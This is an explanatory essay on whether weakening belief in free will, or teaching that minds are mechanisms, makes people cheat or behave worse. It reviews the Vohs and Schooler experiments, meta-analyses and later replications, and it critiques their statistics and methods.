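# Would believing that minds are mere mechanism make people behave worse toward each other?

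## The claim and how it can be tested

Belief in free will is the belief that people control their choices and are responsible for them. Most people hold it. *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) cites a survey of 36 countries in which more than 70 per cent of respondents agreed that their fate was in their own hands. Many scientists hold a mechanistic view of mind, in which thought and decision are wholly the working of physical parts such as neurons. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether both can be true. A more practical question is whether people who came to accept the mechanistic view would treat each other worse.

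Vohs and Schooler were the first to test a version of this question in an experiment, and their students cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. They wrote that the result raises the concern that "advocating a deterministic worldview could undermine moral behavior", and that if so, it would be "imperative" to find ways to insulate the public. But they noted that their experiments involved only petty cheating, and that the same worldview might make people more compassionate toward the mentally ill and less eager for retribution.

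Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, makes a broader case for leaving the public's belief in free will alone. He thinks people lack one kind of free will, libertarian free will, which is the power to have chosen otherwise with exactly the same past, character and circumstances. But he writes in *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality of Illusion* that widespread disbelief in it would be "dire and destructive", and that the illusion is therefore "morally necessary".

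Smilansky (2024) argues in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble* that a society cannot tell people that behaving well matters enormously and also tell them that they will have been blameless if they behave badly. He thinks people who know they will have this excuse will feel less pressure to resist temptation. He also expects that children whose mother raised them through decades of poverty could be glad of her, as one is glad of a durable car, but could no longer give her credit. Society would lose the rule that a state may punish only those who freely did wrong, which he says has protected innocent people whom it would have been useful to punish. Smilansky calls the change a gamble because hardly any society has ever done without the idea of responsibility. That is fair, but it also means that his forecast rests mostly on argument about how people would react.

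Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, expected something close to the reverse, that understanding how brains make choices would make people more forgiving. They imagined a film of a person's own brain choosing between soup and salad, with the soup neurons in red and the salad neurons in blue, until the blue ones prevail. They predicted that jurors who had grown up with such films would stop asking whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage truly deserves to suffer. Courts would still punish people to deter crime and contain those who are dangerous, but retribution for its own sake would come to seem pointless.

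Several philosophers who deny free will are optimists of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) collects their reasons. Derk Pereboom rejects only what he calls basic desert, the idea that people deserve blame simply for having done wrong, whatever good the blame might do. On his view, one can still ask a wrongdoer why she did it, demand an apology and press her to change, in order to protect others and repair the relationship. Thomas Nadelhoffer argues that scholars should correct the public's mistaken beliefs about free will because those beliefs encourage revenge and hatred. Caruso, in *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications*, says that belief in free will has a "dark side": the idea that people get what they deserve encourages excessive punishment and helps to justify inequality. He also recalls the old prediction that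 morality would collapse once people stopped believing in God. Murder rates are higher in very religious countries than in more secular ones. Countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to reveal much about the effects of belief itself, but it does show that such confident forecasts can fail.

The optimists' argument also has a gap, because people who stop believing that offenders deserve punishment do not automatically become more merciful. Beliefs about what offenders deserve limit punishment as well as justifying it. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?*, a study of how people judge impulsive offenders, reports that some theorists fear explanations from brain science will make offenders look unchangeably dangerous, which is a reason to lock them up for longer.

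Both forecasts could also come true. Smilansky worries mainly about what people would permit themselves to do, while Greene and Cohen predict how people would judge others. The same belief might lead a person to cheat a little more and also to become slightly more forgiving.

### Four beliefs that people run together

*Social Neuroscience and the Soul's Last Stand* (Greene, 2006) opens with a line from the writer Tom Wolfe, who imagined brain scans so clear that everyone would see "a piece of machinery" with no self, mind or soul inside. Wolfe moves from one belief to several others as if they belonged together. This debate involves at least four beliefs: that the mind is a mechanism, that determinism is true, that nobody has free will, and that there is no soul.

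Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. A person can accept mechanism without it. Suppose that a diner's brain is nothing but neurons, and that a few random subatomic events help to settle whether she orders soup. Her choice is then wholly physical, yet the past did not fix it. (Greene and Cohen add that the randomness makes her no freer.)

Some people also hold the reverse combination. They are dualists, who believe in a soul or mind over and above the body, but they are also determinists, who think the future is fixed. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025), a review of research on what ordinary people mean by the term, notes that many Singaporeans believe in both immaterial souls and determinism.

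Pereboom denies free will without being a determinist. He argues that a choice settled by chance is no more up to the person than one settled by the past, so people lack the free will they would need to deserve praise or blame, whether or not physics is deterministic.

Finally, a person can give up the soul and keep free will. Most philosophers today do so by accepting compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier causes fix every choice they make. Smilansky's *The Reality of Free Will* (2024) gives the example of a man who picks schnitzel over spaghetti. He is free in this sense as long as he acts on his own preference, without compulsion, and would have taken the spaghetti had he preferred it.

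Questionnaires suggest that the public separates these beliefs too, at least in part. In *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2014) drew on more than 1,500 respondents to build a 15-item scale, with five items each on free will, determinism and dualism. Scores on the three parts did not correlate, so whether someone doubts the soul is a poor guide to whether she doubts free will. But when they asked 330 people a more specific question about free will, 79 per cent agreed that it is the ability to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice were exactly the same. Determinism rules out this libertarian idea of free will. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and Schooler and colleagues do not resolve the conflict.

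These distinctions matter because the messages used in the experiments blur them. An anti-free-will message is a text, list of statements or video meant to weaken belief in free will. Researchers have most often used the Crick text, a passage from *The Astonishing Hypothesis* in which the biologist Francis Crick calls free will an illusion. Caruso objects that the passage teaches a reductionist picture of the mind and may leave readers thinking that their wishes and choices have no effect on what they do. Most philosophers who deny free will think that wishes and choices do have an effect. If people behave badly after reading the Crick text, any one of these beliefs could be the cause, or a combination of them.

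### From a message to a society

Several things have to happen for this worry to come true. A message has to reach people and change what they believe, and the change has to last more than a few hours. The new belief then has to affect how they act, and that effect has to spread widely enough to show up in a society, without laws and habits cancelling it. When the message is about machines, such as the claim that AI systems are mere calculation, people must also apply the idea to human minds.

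A laboratory experiment usually tests the start of the chain and a short-term version of the step to conduct, all within about an hour. Caruso argues that because the reported effects come right after the message, they don't show how people behave once they have had years to get used to the idea.

Calvinism is a rough historical test of the longer stretch. Calvinists believed in predestination, the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, and Smilansky grants that this precludes free will. Yet their societies had strict codes and held people firmly to account. Smilansky concludes that Calvinists never really absorbed the doctrine. If he is right, a teaching that people heard from childhood failed to get past the second link, and a magazine article seems unlikely to do better.

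Vohs and Schooler point to two American trends. The belief that outside forces control one's life rose by more than three quarters of a standard deviation from the 1960s to the 1990s, and the share of students who admitted using a cheat sheet in an exam rose from 34 per cent in 1969 to 68 per cent in 1989. This is weak evidence of a link because so much else changed in those decades, and Vohs and Schooler themselves mention that cheating may have grown for many reasons.

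One way this belief could affect conduct is by giving people an excuse. Vohs and Schooler suggest that denying free will may provide "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes". Smilansky describes a junior manager who keeps parking in spaces reserved for disabled drivers and blames determinism when challenged. Smilansky finds this absurd, since nothing is stopping the man from moving his car. But a philosophically bad excuse can still persuade the person who uses it, so the question has to be tested with data.

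The belief might also make people behave worse by reducing their effort. If people think they do not control their actions, they may stop trying to, which Vohs and Schooler call a "why bother?" mentality. This predicts that they will do worse even when they have nothing to excuse. In an experiment by Schooler and colleagues, 63 participants read about free will and then tried not to think of a purple elephant. Those who read that free will is an illusion did no worse than those who read that it is real. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the message barely lowered belief in free will and the groups were small.

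Beliefs about minds may also change how people regard others. Greene and Cohen observe that nobody resents the rain for ruining a picnic, though anyone would resent a person who turned a hose on it. We resent things that seem to have minds, and we intuitively think of a mind as something that acts without being pushed by prior causes. Greene and Cohen write that once we look at people as physical systems, we cannot see them as any more blameworthy or praiseworthy than bricks. They welcome the loss of blame, but we also feel no gratitude or sympathy toward bricks, which is a reason to share Smilansky's fear. Psychologists use the term mechanistic dehumanization for seeing a person as machine-like, without warmth, feeling or depth. The same shift in perception could therefore make people gentler toward offenders and colder toward everyone, and theory alone does not settle which effect would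 be larger.

### Testing the claim in an experiment

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign participants to read either an anti-free-will message or a neutral one, so that honest and dishonest people are spread about evenly between the groups. They then use a questionnaire to see whether the message changed the belief it was meant to change, which is called the manipulation check. Finally, they give participants an opportunity to misbehave, such as a test on which participants score and pay themselves. Any difference in conduct between the groups is called the downstream effect.

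Random assignment shows that the message caused the difference in behavior. It is harder to establish that the *belief* caused it, because a message can affect readers in other ways. Caruso suggests that people may cheat after hearing a scientific authority mock any belief they cherish, and proposes testing this by having patriotic Americans read Noam Chomsky's attacks on their country and seeing whether they cheat too. Participants may also guess what the researcher expects and answer accordingly. To reduce this demand effect, some experimenters present the reading and the later task as unrelated studies.

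Researchers report the result as an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, people who read the Crick text averaged 13.6 on belief in free will and people who read the neutral passage averaged 16.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.67 in each group. Dividing the 3.2-point gap by 2.67 gives an effect size, written *d*, of 1.2. A close variant, *g*, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, the average member of one group scores above about 58 per cent of the other group, and at 1.2, above about 88 per cent. With only 30 participants, the data are consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.0.

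That imprecision leads to small-study bias, the pattern in which small studies report larger effects than big ones. Suppose a message has a true effect of 0.2 on cheating, and twenty laboratories each test it on 15 people per group. Chance will scatter their results from about −0.5 to 0.9. With groups this small, a result must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and one or two of the twenty will do so by luck. If journals print only those, readers will think the effect is nearly four times its real size. With 500 people per group, the threshold falls to about 0.12, so a study can report the true effect and still get published. The pattern can also arise without selective publication, for instance when small studies use stronger messages under closer supervision.

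Preregistration deals with a related problem. If a researcher measures five unrelated kinds of misconduct and the message affects none of them, there is still about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will cross the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Reporting only that one would make a chance result look like a discovery. In a preregistered study, the researcher publicly files the hypothesis, measures and analysis before collecting the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the report. Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) preregistered four of their five studies when they set out to repeat the 2008 work in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, and the samples ranged from 162 to 982 people.

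## How far reading a text changes belief in free will

In more than a hundred experiments, psychologists have tested whether messages change people's belief in free will. On average, the messages lower it slightly, and they also change other beliefs.

### What participants read

Crick wrote *The Astonishing Hypothesis* to argue against the idea of a soul. The extract from his publisher, Simon & Schuster, begins with the Roman Catholic catechism, which defines the soul as a living being without a body, "having reason and free will". Crick replies that a person's joys, memories, ambitions and sense of free will are only the behavior of a great many nerve cells and the molecules in them. Discover's *Free Will Is In The Brain* reprints the start of the version that one team gave to participants. That text includes the line "Who you are is nothing but a pack of neurons" and then discusses the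 religious belief in a spirit that survives death.

Crick tells readers that most scientists now regard free will as an illusion. According to Wisniewski, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Relating free will beliefs and attitudes*, he also argues that people make up their conscious reasons for a choice after unconscious brain activity has settled it, and he compares belief in free will to the theory that the Earth is flat. Nadelhoffer and colleagues note in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* that the handout also included Crick's photograph and a few lines about who he was. The control group reads another passage from the same book, about consciousness, that doesn't mention free will.

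A participant therefore reads several claims at once: that people are made of neurons, that they have no soul, that their reasons come too late to matter, and that a Nobel laureate thinks it backward to disagree. Scientific American's *Free Will versus the Programmed Brain* also objects that the text is bleak. Someone who has just read that she is a pack of neurons may care less about behaving well in an experiment. Vohs and Schooler measured mood after the reading and found no difference between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring, although people can find a picture of the world bleak without reporting a worse mood a few minutes later.

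In their second experiment, Vohs and Schooler adapted Velten statements, which are named after a psychologist who used them in 1968 to change people's moods. Each participant got a booklet of 15 statements, each on its own page, and thought about each one for a minute until a recorded voice told them to move on. One group read sentences in favor of free will, such as "Avoiding temptation requires that I exert my free will." A neutral group read facts, such as "Sugar cane and sugar beets are grown in 112 countries." The determinism group read that free will contradicts the laws of science, and that people are ultimately "biological computers" designed by evolution, built by genes and programmed by the environment.

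In the classic experiments, people read that they lack free will and, in blunt terms, that they are machines. The results therefore bear directly on what happens when people hear that minds are mere mechanism.

### What the questionnaires ask

Most researchers check whether the message worked with one of two questionnaires. The Free Will and Determinism scale, known in its current version as FAD-Plus, has 27 items, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. It has four parts:

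- free will ("People have complete free will")
- scientific determinism ("Your genes determine your future")
- fatalistic determinism ("I believe that the future has already been determined by fate")
- unpredictability ("People's futures cannot be predicted")

Schooler and colleagues describe the Free Will Inventory, a 15-item scale on free will, determinism and dualism. One of its free-will items is "How people's lives unfold is completely up to them".

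The two questionnaires define determinism differently. The Inventory's items are about whether earlier events fix everything that happens, which is close to the philosophers' definition. The FAD-Plus items are mainly about genes and environment. A person could agree that genes determine her future and still think that chance plays some part in it. She could also reject that item because she thinks that upbringing, illness and many other causes fix the future together with her genes. People's scores can therefore change on one part of a questionnaire and not on another. In one of Nadelhoffer and colleagues' studies, Velten statements raised belief in scientific determinism but left belief in free will unchanged.

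Both questionnaires are also open to demand effects, because participants answer them minutes after reading that free will is an illusion and can easily guess which answer the experimenter wants.

### The size of the shift

In 2022 an international team of psychologists, including Schooler, published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The team searched for published work up to July 2019 and asked researchers and mailing lists for unpublished results. It left out questionnaires that put free will and determinism at opposite ends of a single scale, because an answer on such a scale cannot show which belief has changed.

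Anti-free-will messages lowered belief in free will by *g* = 0.29 across 119 experiments, and raised belief in determinism by *g* = 0.17 across the 53 experiments that measured it. After reading such a message, the average person believed in free will less than about 61 per cent of the comparison group did. That figure would be 50 per cent if the messages had no effect.

The average hides large differences between experiments, and the team looked for what might explain them.

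| Experiments in which... | Change in belief in free will (*g*) | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| the comparison group read something neutral | −0.18 | 72 |
| the comparison group read a message for free will | −0.42 | 64 |
| participants read a text only | −0.18 | 58 |
| participants read statements only | −0.29 | 35 |
| participants watched a video | −0.41 | 12 |
| participants read a text and statements | −0.79 | 8 |
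| participants answered right after the message | −0.38 | 51 |
| participants answered after another task | −0.21 | 49 |
| the results were published | −0.51 | 26 |
| the results were unpublished | −0.23 | 93 |

The overall figure of 0.29 is hard to interpret because it depends on what the comparison group read. When that group reads a message in favor of free will, the gap between the groups includes the effects of both messages, which push belief in opposite directions. 0.18 is the better estimate of how an article against free will affects a reader who would otherwise have read about something else.

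The same problem affects the most striking number in the table, the 0.79 for a text combined with statements. All eight experiments behind it used a pro-free-will comparison group, so it overstates the effect of the combination itself. But when the team looked only at experiments with that kind of comparison group, the combination still changed belief more than a text or statements alone. Meeting the same idea in two forms probably does shift people further, though eight experiments are limited evidence.

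Belief in free will also seems to fall further when participants work with the message. It fell by 0.46 when they had to summarize or rewrite the message straight away, and by 0.22 when they only read or watched it. The team suggests that people take in an argument more deeply when they put it in their own words. That is plausible, but writing out the case against free will also gives participants a strong hint about what the study is for, which may affect the answers they give.

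Published experiments found effects about twice as large as unpublished ones did. The unpublished experiments seem to have been better, since they had slightly larger groups (96 people on average against 85) and more of them used a validated questionnaire (74 per cent against 53). Their smaller figure is therefore more trustworthy. But selective publication does not explain the whole effect. Belief in free will fell significantly in the unpublished experiments too, and two standard corrections for small-study bias left the estimate at about 0.3. The evidence for an effect on belief in determinism is weaker, since one of the corrections cut that effect to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

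All these figures are far below those from the studies that started the field. The Crick text lowered belief by 0.17 on average in 48 experiments, but by 1.2, about seven times as much, in Vohs and Schooler's first experiment. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested whether an earlier attempt to repeat that experiment had failed because readers found Crick hard to follow and because the belief scale was unreliable. They revised the procedure, and the new scale was more reliable, but the messages still left belief in free will unchanged (*d* = 0.064).

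Wisniewski and colleagues ran one of the most careful single tests. It was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they collected data. They recruited 1,056 Americans online and measured their beliefs. Two weeks later they had half read the Crick text and half read the passage on consciousness, then measured everyone's beliefs again. Participants had to spend at least five minutes reading, write down the three main messages, and describe how one of them had proved true in their own lives.

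Despite this effort, belief in free will fell by only *d* = 0.23 relative to the control group. On a scale from −1 (firm disbelief) to 1 (firm belief), the whole sample averaged 0.28 before the reading. Afterwards the control group averaged 0.25 and the Crick group 0.18. The typical reader of Crick still believed in free will, but slightly less firmly. Of the 528 people in the Crick group, 56 wrote that he was wrong, and belief in free will rose among those 56.

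Wisniewski and colleagues had also expected that people who value free will highly would resist giving up their belief in it. Participants scored far higher on valuing free will (0.65) than on believing in it. But those who valued it most changed their belief about as much as everyone else.

### The messages also move belief in the soul

The 2022 team found that the messages also weakened a belief they were not aimed at. In the experiments that used the Free Will Inventory, belief in free will fell by 0.25 and belief in dualism, the view that the mind is more than a mechanism, fell by 0.29. The difference between those figures could easily be chance, so the messages seem to have reduced belief in dualism at least as much as belief in free will. This is hardly surprising given what Crick wrote.

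If readers of the Crick text do cheat more, a weaker belief in the soul could be part of the reason, perhaps because they no longer expect to answer for their lives after death. But if the messages weaken dualism, the experiments are also more useful to anyone who worries more about the mechanistic view than about free will. They have then already tested, in a mild form, what people do when they come to see the mind as more of a machine.

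Wisniewski and colleagues did not find the spill-over to dualism. They had predicted it because an attack on dualism is one of Crick's main arguments, but his text lowered belief in dualism by only 0.07, which could be chance. Their sample was large enough to make a true effect as big as 0.29 very unlikely under their conditions. The pooled figure may differ because it combines different messages and includes comparisons with pro-free-will texts. For the Crick text against a neutral passage, the single large experiment is probably the better guide. It doesn't settle whether other messages, such as the "biological computers" statements, weaken belief in dualism more.

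### Whether the shift lasts

In the table, belief fell by 0.38 in experiments that measured it immediately and by 0.21 in those that measured it after another task. The gap may have other causes, since these are different experiments, but it suggests that the effect starts to fade within the session. If so, some participants may have moved back toward their old view before they had the chance to cheat.

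Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026) followed people for longer in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, another registered report with three experiments. Participants read either an anti-free-will text or a control text. In the first experiment, those who read the anti-free-will text believed less in free will than the control group, both that day and the next. The second experiment repeated this result and found that the difference was still there a week later.

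It would be surprising if one short text changed people's view of free will for a week. But participants who return to the same study, see questions about free will and remember the text can easily guess what the researchers expect. In their third experiment, Genschow and colleagues therefore made sure that participants would not connect the later questionnaire with the reading, and they no longer found a lasting effect.

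The simplest explanation is that much of the lasting effect in the first two experiments was a demand effect, meaning that people reported what they thought the researchers wanted. A more generous explanation is that returning to the same study reminded people of Crick's argument, and they found it convincing each time they remembered it. On either explanation, readers go back to their earlier beliefs when nothing reminds them of the text. But this was one short reading, so the result does not show what would happen to someone who met the same idea every week for years.

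The third experiment also casts some doubt on the older results. Nearly all of them come from questionnaires that participants filled in during the same session as the message, when they could most easily see the link between the two. If demand effects can explain a difference a week later, they can presumably explain part of a difference five minutes later, so the true change in belief may be smaller than 0.18.

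### What people hear in the word "determined"

Suppose a woman hears a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella. If determinism is true, the past had already fixed that she would hear the forecast, want to stay dry and decide to take the umbrella. Her decision is still one of the causes of her taking it, because she would have left it at home if she had decided otherwise. Many people seem to think determinism means instead that she would have ended up with the umbrella *whatever* she decided.

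The philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray call this bypassing, because it treats the causes of an action as if they did not work through the person's own thoughts. They described to participants a universe in which earlier events fix everything, then asked whether people there are responsible for what they do and whether their decisions affect what they do. Participants who thought that nobody there was responsible also tended to think that decisions had no effect. Nahmias and Murray concluded that many people who seem to find determinism incompatible with free will are really objecting to bypassing, which determinism does not imply.

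David Rose and Shaun Nichols interpret the evidence the other way round. In their view, people think that earlier causes cannot fix a decision, so when they hear about a determined universe they conclude that nobody in it really decides anything. If they are right, people say that decisions have no effect because they think free will is gone, not because they have misunderstood determinism. Both sides agree that many people come away from a description of determinism thinking that decisions do nothing, which is what matters for the experiments.

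The ordinary understanding of free will makes this more likely. Lam and Yeung reviewed 36 studies with more than 10,000 participants and concluded that most people understand free will mainly as the ability to choose in line with their own goals and desires, without coercion. Someone who understands it that way and reads that free will is an illusion may conclude that her goals and desires don't affect what she does.

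Crick's readers have even more grounds to think that their reasoning plays no part in what they do, a view known as bypassing. If he tells them that their reasons are made up after their neurons have already determined what they will do, he is telling them something close to that, and they have understood him correctly. There is a trace of this in the meta-analysis too. The messages raised belief in fate by 0.13 on the FAD-Plus, although a neuroscientific case against free will doesn't support the idea of destiny.

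To test the effect of the mechanistic view by itself, researchers would need a message like "your decisions are events in your brain, and they are what makes you act", which combines mechanism with a denial of bypassing. If people behaved worse after reading the Crick text but not after reading this message, the harm would come from the idea that decisions do nothing. Writers who describe the mind as a mechanism could then avoid most of the harm by explaining that decisions cause actions.

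Because the shift in belief is small, any resulting change in conduct should be small too. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, the correlation between belief in free will and cheating was −0.53. If that figure is right and belief causes all of the correlation, a text that lowers belief by 0.18 standard deviations would raise cheating by about 0.18 × 0.53, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A researcher would need more than 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, while Vohs and Schooler had 30 people in all.

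## The cheating experiments and their replications

The fear that people cheat more when they doubt free will rests mainly on two experiments by Vohs and Schooler, who tested 149 students. Other psychologists have since tested more than 2,700 people on the same or similar tasks and found almost no effect. The details of the tasks matter because a test of cheating can go wrong for reasons unrelated to free will.

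### Twenty sums and a faulty program

In the first experiment, Vohs and Schooler tested 30 undergraduates one at a time. Each read one of the two Crick passages and filled in the questionnaires.

Next, each student sat at a computer and did 20 sums in their head, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The experimenter said that a glitch in the program would make the answer appear on the screen while the student was still calculating, unless the student pressed the space bar. The experimenter added that nobody would know who had pressed it, but asked the students to solve the problems honestly. In fact, the computer was counting the presses.

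The cheating score was 20 minus the number of presses. Students who had read the Crick text let the answer appear on 14.00 sums on average, and the others on 9.67.

When Vohs and Schooler accounted for each student's belief score, the text the student had read no longer predicted cheating. This would be expected if the text worked by changing the belief. But they randomly assigned only the texts, so the belief may not have caused the cheating. A student who is lax about rules may also be quicker to agree that people cannot help what they do.

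In this test, doing nothing counts as cheating. A student who got absorbed in a sum and forgot to press the space bar gets the same score as one who deliberately waited for the answer. Even the students who had read nothing against free will "cheated" on almost half the sums, and some of that was probably inattention. Vohs and Schooler granted that the text may have made people passive rather than dishonest, and they compared the behavior to keeping the extra change when a shop clerk hands over too much. It is also unclear whether the students were paid for right answers. Vohs and Schooler mention no payment, although Nadelhoffer and colleagues describe one. Without payment, a student who looked at the answers gained only some relief from arithmetic.

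The printed statistics do not add up either. A *t*-value is the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap, so anyone can check it from the averages, the standard deviations (here 4.17 and 5.58) and the group sizes. With 15 students in each group:

*t* = (14.00 − 9.67) / √((4.17² + 5.58²) / 15) = 4.33 / 1.80 ≈ 2.4

Vohs and Schooler report a t statistic of 3.04 for the difference in cheating between their two groups, but their published means and standard deviations give at most about 2.44, however the 30 students were divided. A value of 2.4 is still statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 per cent of the time, compared with half a per cent for 3.04. The effect size is 0.88, and the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.6.

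### An envelope of dollar coins

For the second experiment, Vohs and Schooler wanted a test in which people had to do something to cheat. They recruited 122 undergraduates but excluded one who was a friend of the experimenter and two who had come alone and so could not feel anonymous.

The students who had a chance to cheat came in groups of two to five and sat in separate booths. They each read one of the three sets of Velten statements, then received 15 practice problems from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American entrance test for postgraduate study. The experimenter promised them a dollar for each correct answer.

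The experimenter then looked at her phone and said she had forgotten a meeting. She told the students to work for up to 15 minutes, mark their own answers and pay themselves from an envelope of dollar coins. She also told them to shred their answer sheets afterward, because she did not have permission to keep them. She left the room and waited outside.

Two more groups had no chance to cheat, because the experimenter marked their answers and paid them. Vohs and Schooler had one of these groups read the anti-free-will statements first, to check whether the statements made people better at the problems, and found that they did not. The students who read those statements and paid themselves left with more money than any other group. Those who read statements in favor of free will took no less than those who read neutral facts.

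Because of the shredder, nobody knows what any one student did. Vohs and Schooler divided the number of coins each group took by the number of people in it. A single student who grabbed a handful would have made the others in the group look dishonest too, and they acknowledge that perhaps only one or two people in each group cheated.

The grouping also weakens the published statistical test, which treats the 119 students as 119 separate pieces of evidence. Students in the same session share one average, so together they supply only one piece of evidence. A corrected version of Vohs and Schooler's paper, on the website of Vohs's university, reduces the count to 72. That fits a simple reading in which 46 students took the test alone and the 73 who paid themselves came in about 26 sessions, with each lone student and each session counted once.

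In the corrected version, the *t*-value comparing the key group with the other four falls from 4.48 to 2.68. A test of whether the five groups differ at all now just misses significance (*p* = .068). Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated an effect size of 0.84 from the original *t*-value, and the same formula gives about 0.65 from the corrected one. The finding still holds, but it probably depends on about nine sessions of students who read the anti-free-will statements.

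The corrected version still contains the 3.04 from the first experiment. It also repeats a *t*-value of 12.54 for the difference in belief between the pro-free-will group and the neutral group, although the averages imply about 2.3. The original evidence was therefore weaker than it looked to the hundreds of researchers who later cited it, though none of this shows that the effect is absent.

### The first attempts to repeat the result

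Rolf Zwaan (2013) chose to replicate the experiment with the sums for a student course, partly because he thought it would work. His group tested 150 paid online workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Reading the Crick text did not lower their belief in free will. Those who read it cheated slightly less than the control group, letting the answer appear on an average of 4.53 sums compared with 5.97, though chance could explain the difference. Belief in free will and cheating were practically uncorrelated.

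About half of Zwaan's participants did not believe the story about the glitch, which critics saw as a fatal flaw. But he found no effect among those who did, and Vohs and Schooler did not report how many of their own students believed the story. Zwaan's participants also read at a normal speed, and most said they were in a quiet room. When he picked out 30 people who resembled undergraduates in age and education, he again found no effect.

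Zwaan also learned from Vohs that the original participants were students at the University of Utah, and that about half were active in the Mormon Church, which emphasizes free will in its teaching. The published article does not mention this. Zwaan could not rule out that it affected the results.

Some critics thought that the effect needed a live experimenter who could make the glitch sound real. Zwaan replied that if the result depends on the experimenter's acting, the article should have described the performance, since otherwise nobody can repeat the study. His group then ran the test again in a laboratory with 60 people. Those who read the Crick text let an average of 3.77 answers appear and the control group 2.93, an effect size of 0.23. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few people the true effect could be anything from about −0.3 to 0.7. In both of his studies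 people cheated far less than the Utah students, whose control group had let almost ten answers appear.

In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. On average, the effects were half as large as in the originals. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the experiment with the sums, the most cited study on the list. *Another failure to replicate a much-cited study on free will and cheating* (2015), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the New York Times's summary that the effect pointed the same way as the original but was far weaker. The replicators suspected that their participants had engaged with the text less closely than the original participants had. Nadelhoffer and colleagues add that the text had not changed belief in free will.

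That is a serious limitation. If a message leaves belief where it was, the experiment cannot show what happens when belief changes.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, did weaken people's belief in free will. They had 1,080 people on Mechanical Turk rewrite 15 Velten statements in their own words. Those who got the anti-free-will statements then rated their agreement with "I have free will" at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 83 in the control group. The effect size was 0.64 on this item but only 0.21 on a multi-item questionnaire.

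They then gave 363 of these people a chance to steal. Each participant watched a screen that supposedly searched for another worker, and was told they could take up to a dollar from that person, in ten-cent steps, anonymously and without retaliation. The two groups stole almost the same amount (*d* = 0.08, 95 per cent interval −0.12 to 0.29). The anti-free-will statements had also slightly worsened people's mood, which Vohs and Schooler had not found, but even that did not make them steal more.

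Monroe and colleagues replaced the original cheating task with one of their own, so their study was not a direct replication. Their task may be the better test of the worry that people would behave worse, though, since taking a stranger's money is more plainly wrong than failing to press a space bar.

In *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick and colleagues set out to improve on Embley's attempt. They randomly assigned 621 people to either a close copy of the experiment or a revised version. The revisions made no difference, and in the two versions combined, cheating did not differ between people who had read a text arguing against free will and people who had not (*d* = 0.076, interval −0.082 to 0.22).

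As in Zwaan's data, participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat. This finding is informative even though the text failed to change belief, because it concerns the beliefs people held when tested, whatever their source. The original sample of 30 showed a close link between belief and cheating, but the sample of 621 showed none.

### Five studies with 2,499 people

Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran the most thorough set of replications. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk who had completed at least 500 tasks with a success rate of 98 per cent. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or reported having taken part in a similar study.

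Two of the five studies tested only whether the Velten statements change belief. In Study 1, 162 people saw each statement for 30 seconds, half as long as in 2008. Those who read the anti-free-will statements believed in free will slightly more than the control group did (3.82 against 3.66 on a five-point scale), though this could be chance. In Study 4, 804 people saw each statement for the full minute. This time belief fell, by 0.13 standard deviations on the questionnaire and by 0.43 on a slider rating agreement with "I have free will".

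The other three studies included a chance to cheat. In Study 2, 283 people read either the Crick text or the control passage, summarized it, and answered questions about their beliefs and mood. Nadelhoffer and colleagues then told them that a separate study was beginning, an intelligence test with 15 questions taken from the GRE and the Law School Admission Test. Participants worked with pencil and paper, saw the correct answers, and reported how many they got right. The ten highest scorers would each receive a $10 bonus. Nobody else could see the paper, so participants could overstate their scores without being caught.

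Readers of the Crick text reported 9.52 correct answers and the control group reported 10.34, which is the opposite of what the original result predicts. Nadelhoffer and colleagues wondered whether the text's effect had worn off while participants filled in the questionnaires, so in Study 3, with 268 people, they gave the test straight after the reading. The Crick readers reported 9.78 correct answers and the control group 10.08. Participants also judged six kinds of business conduct, including nepotism and misleading marketing, and the Crick text made no difference to their answers.

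The text did not change belief in free will in either study by more than chance could explain. Study 5 therefore combined the Velten statements, which had worked in Study 4, with the same cheating task and a much larger sample of 982 people, 491 in each group.

This time the message did change belief, by 0.15 standard deviations on the questionnaire and 0.29 on the slider. But people who read the anti-free-will statements reported 9.88 correct answers, compared with 10.11 in the control group.

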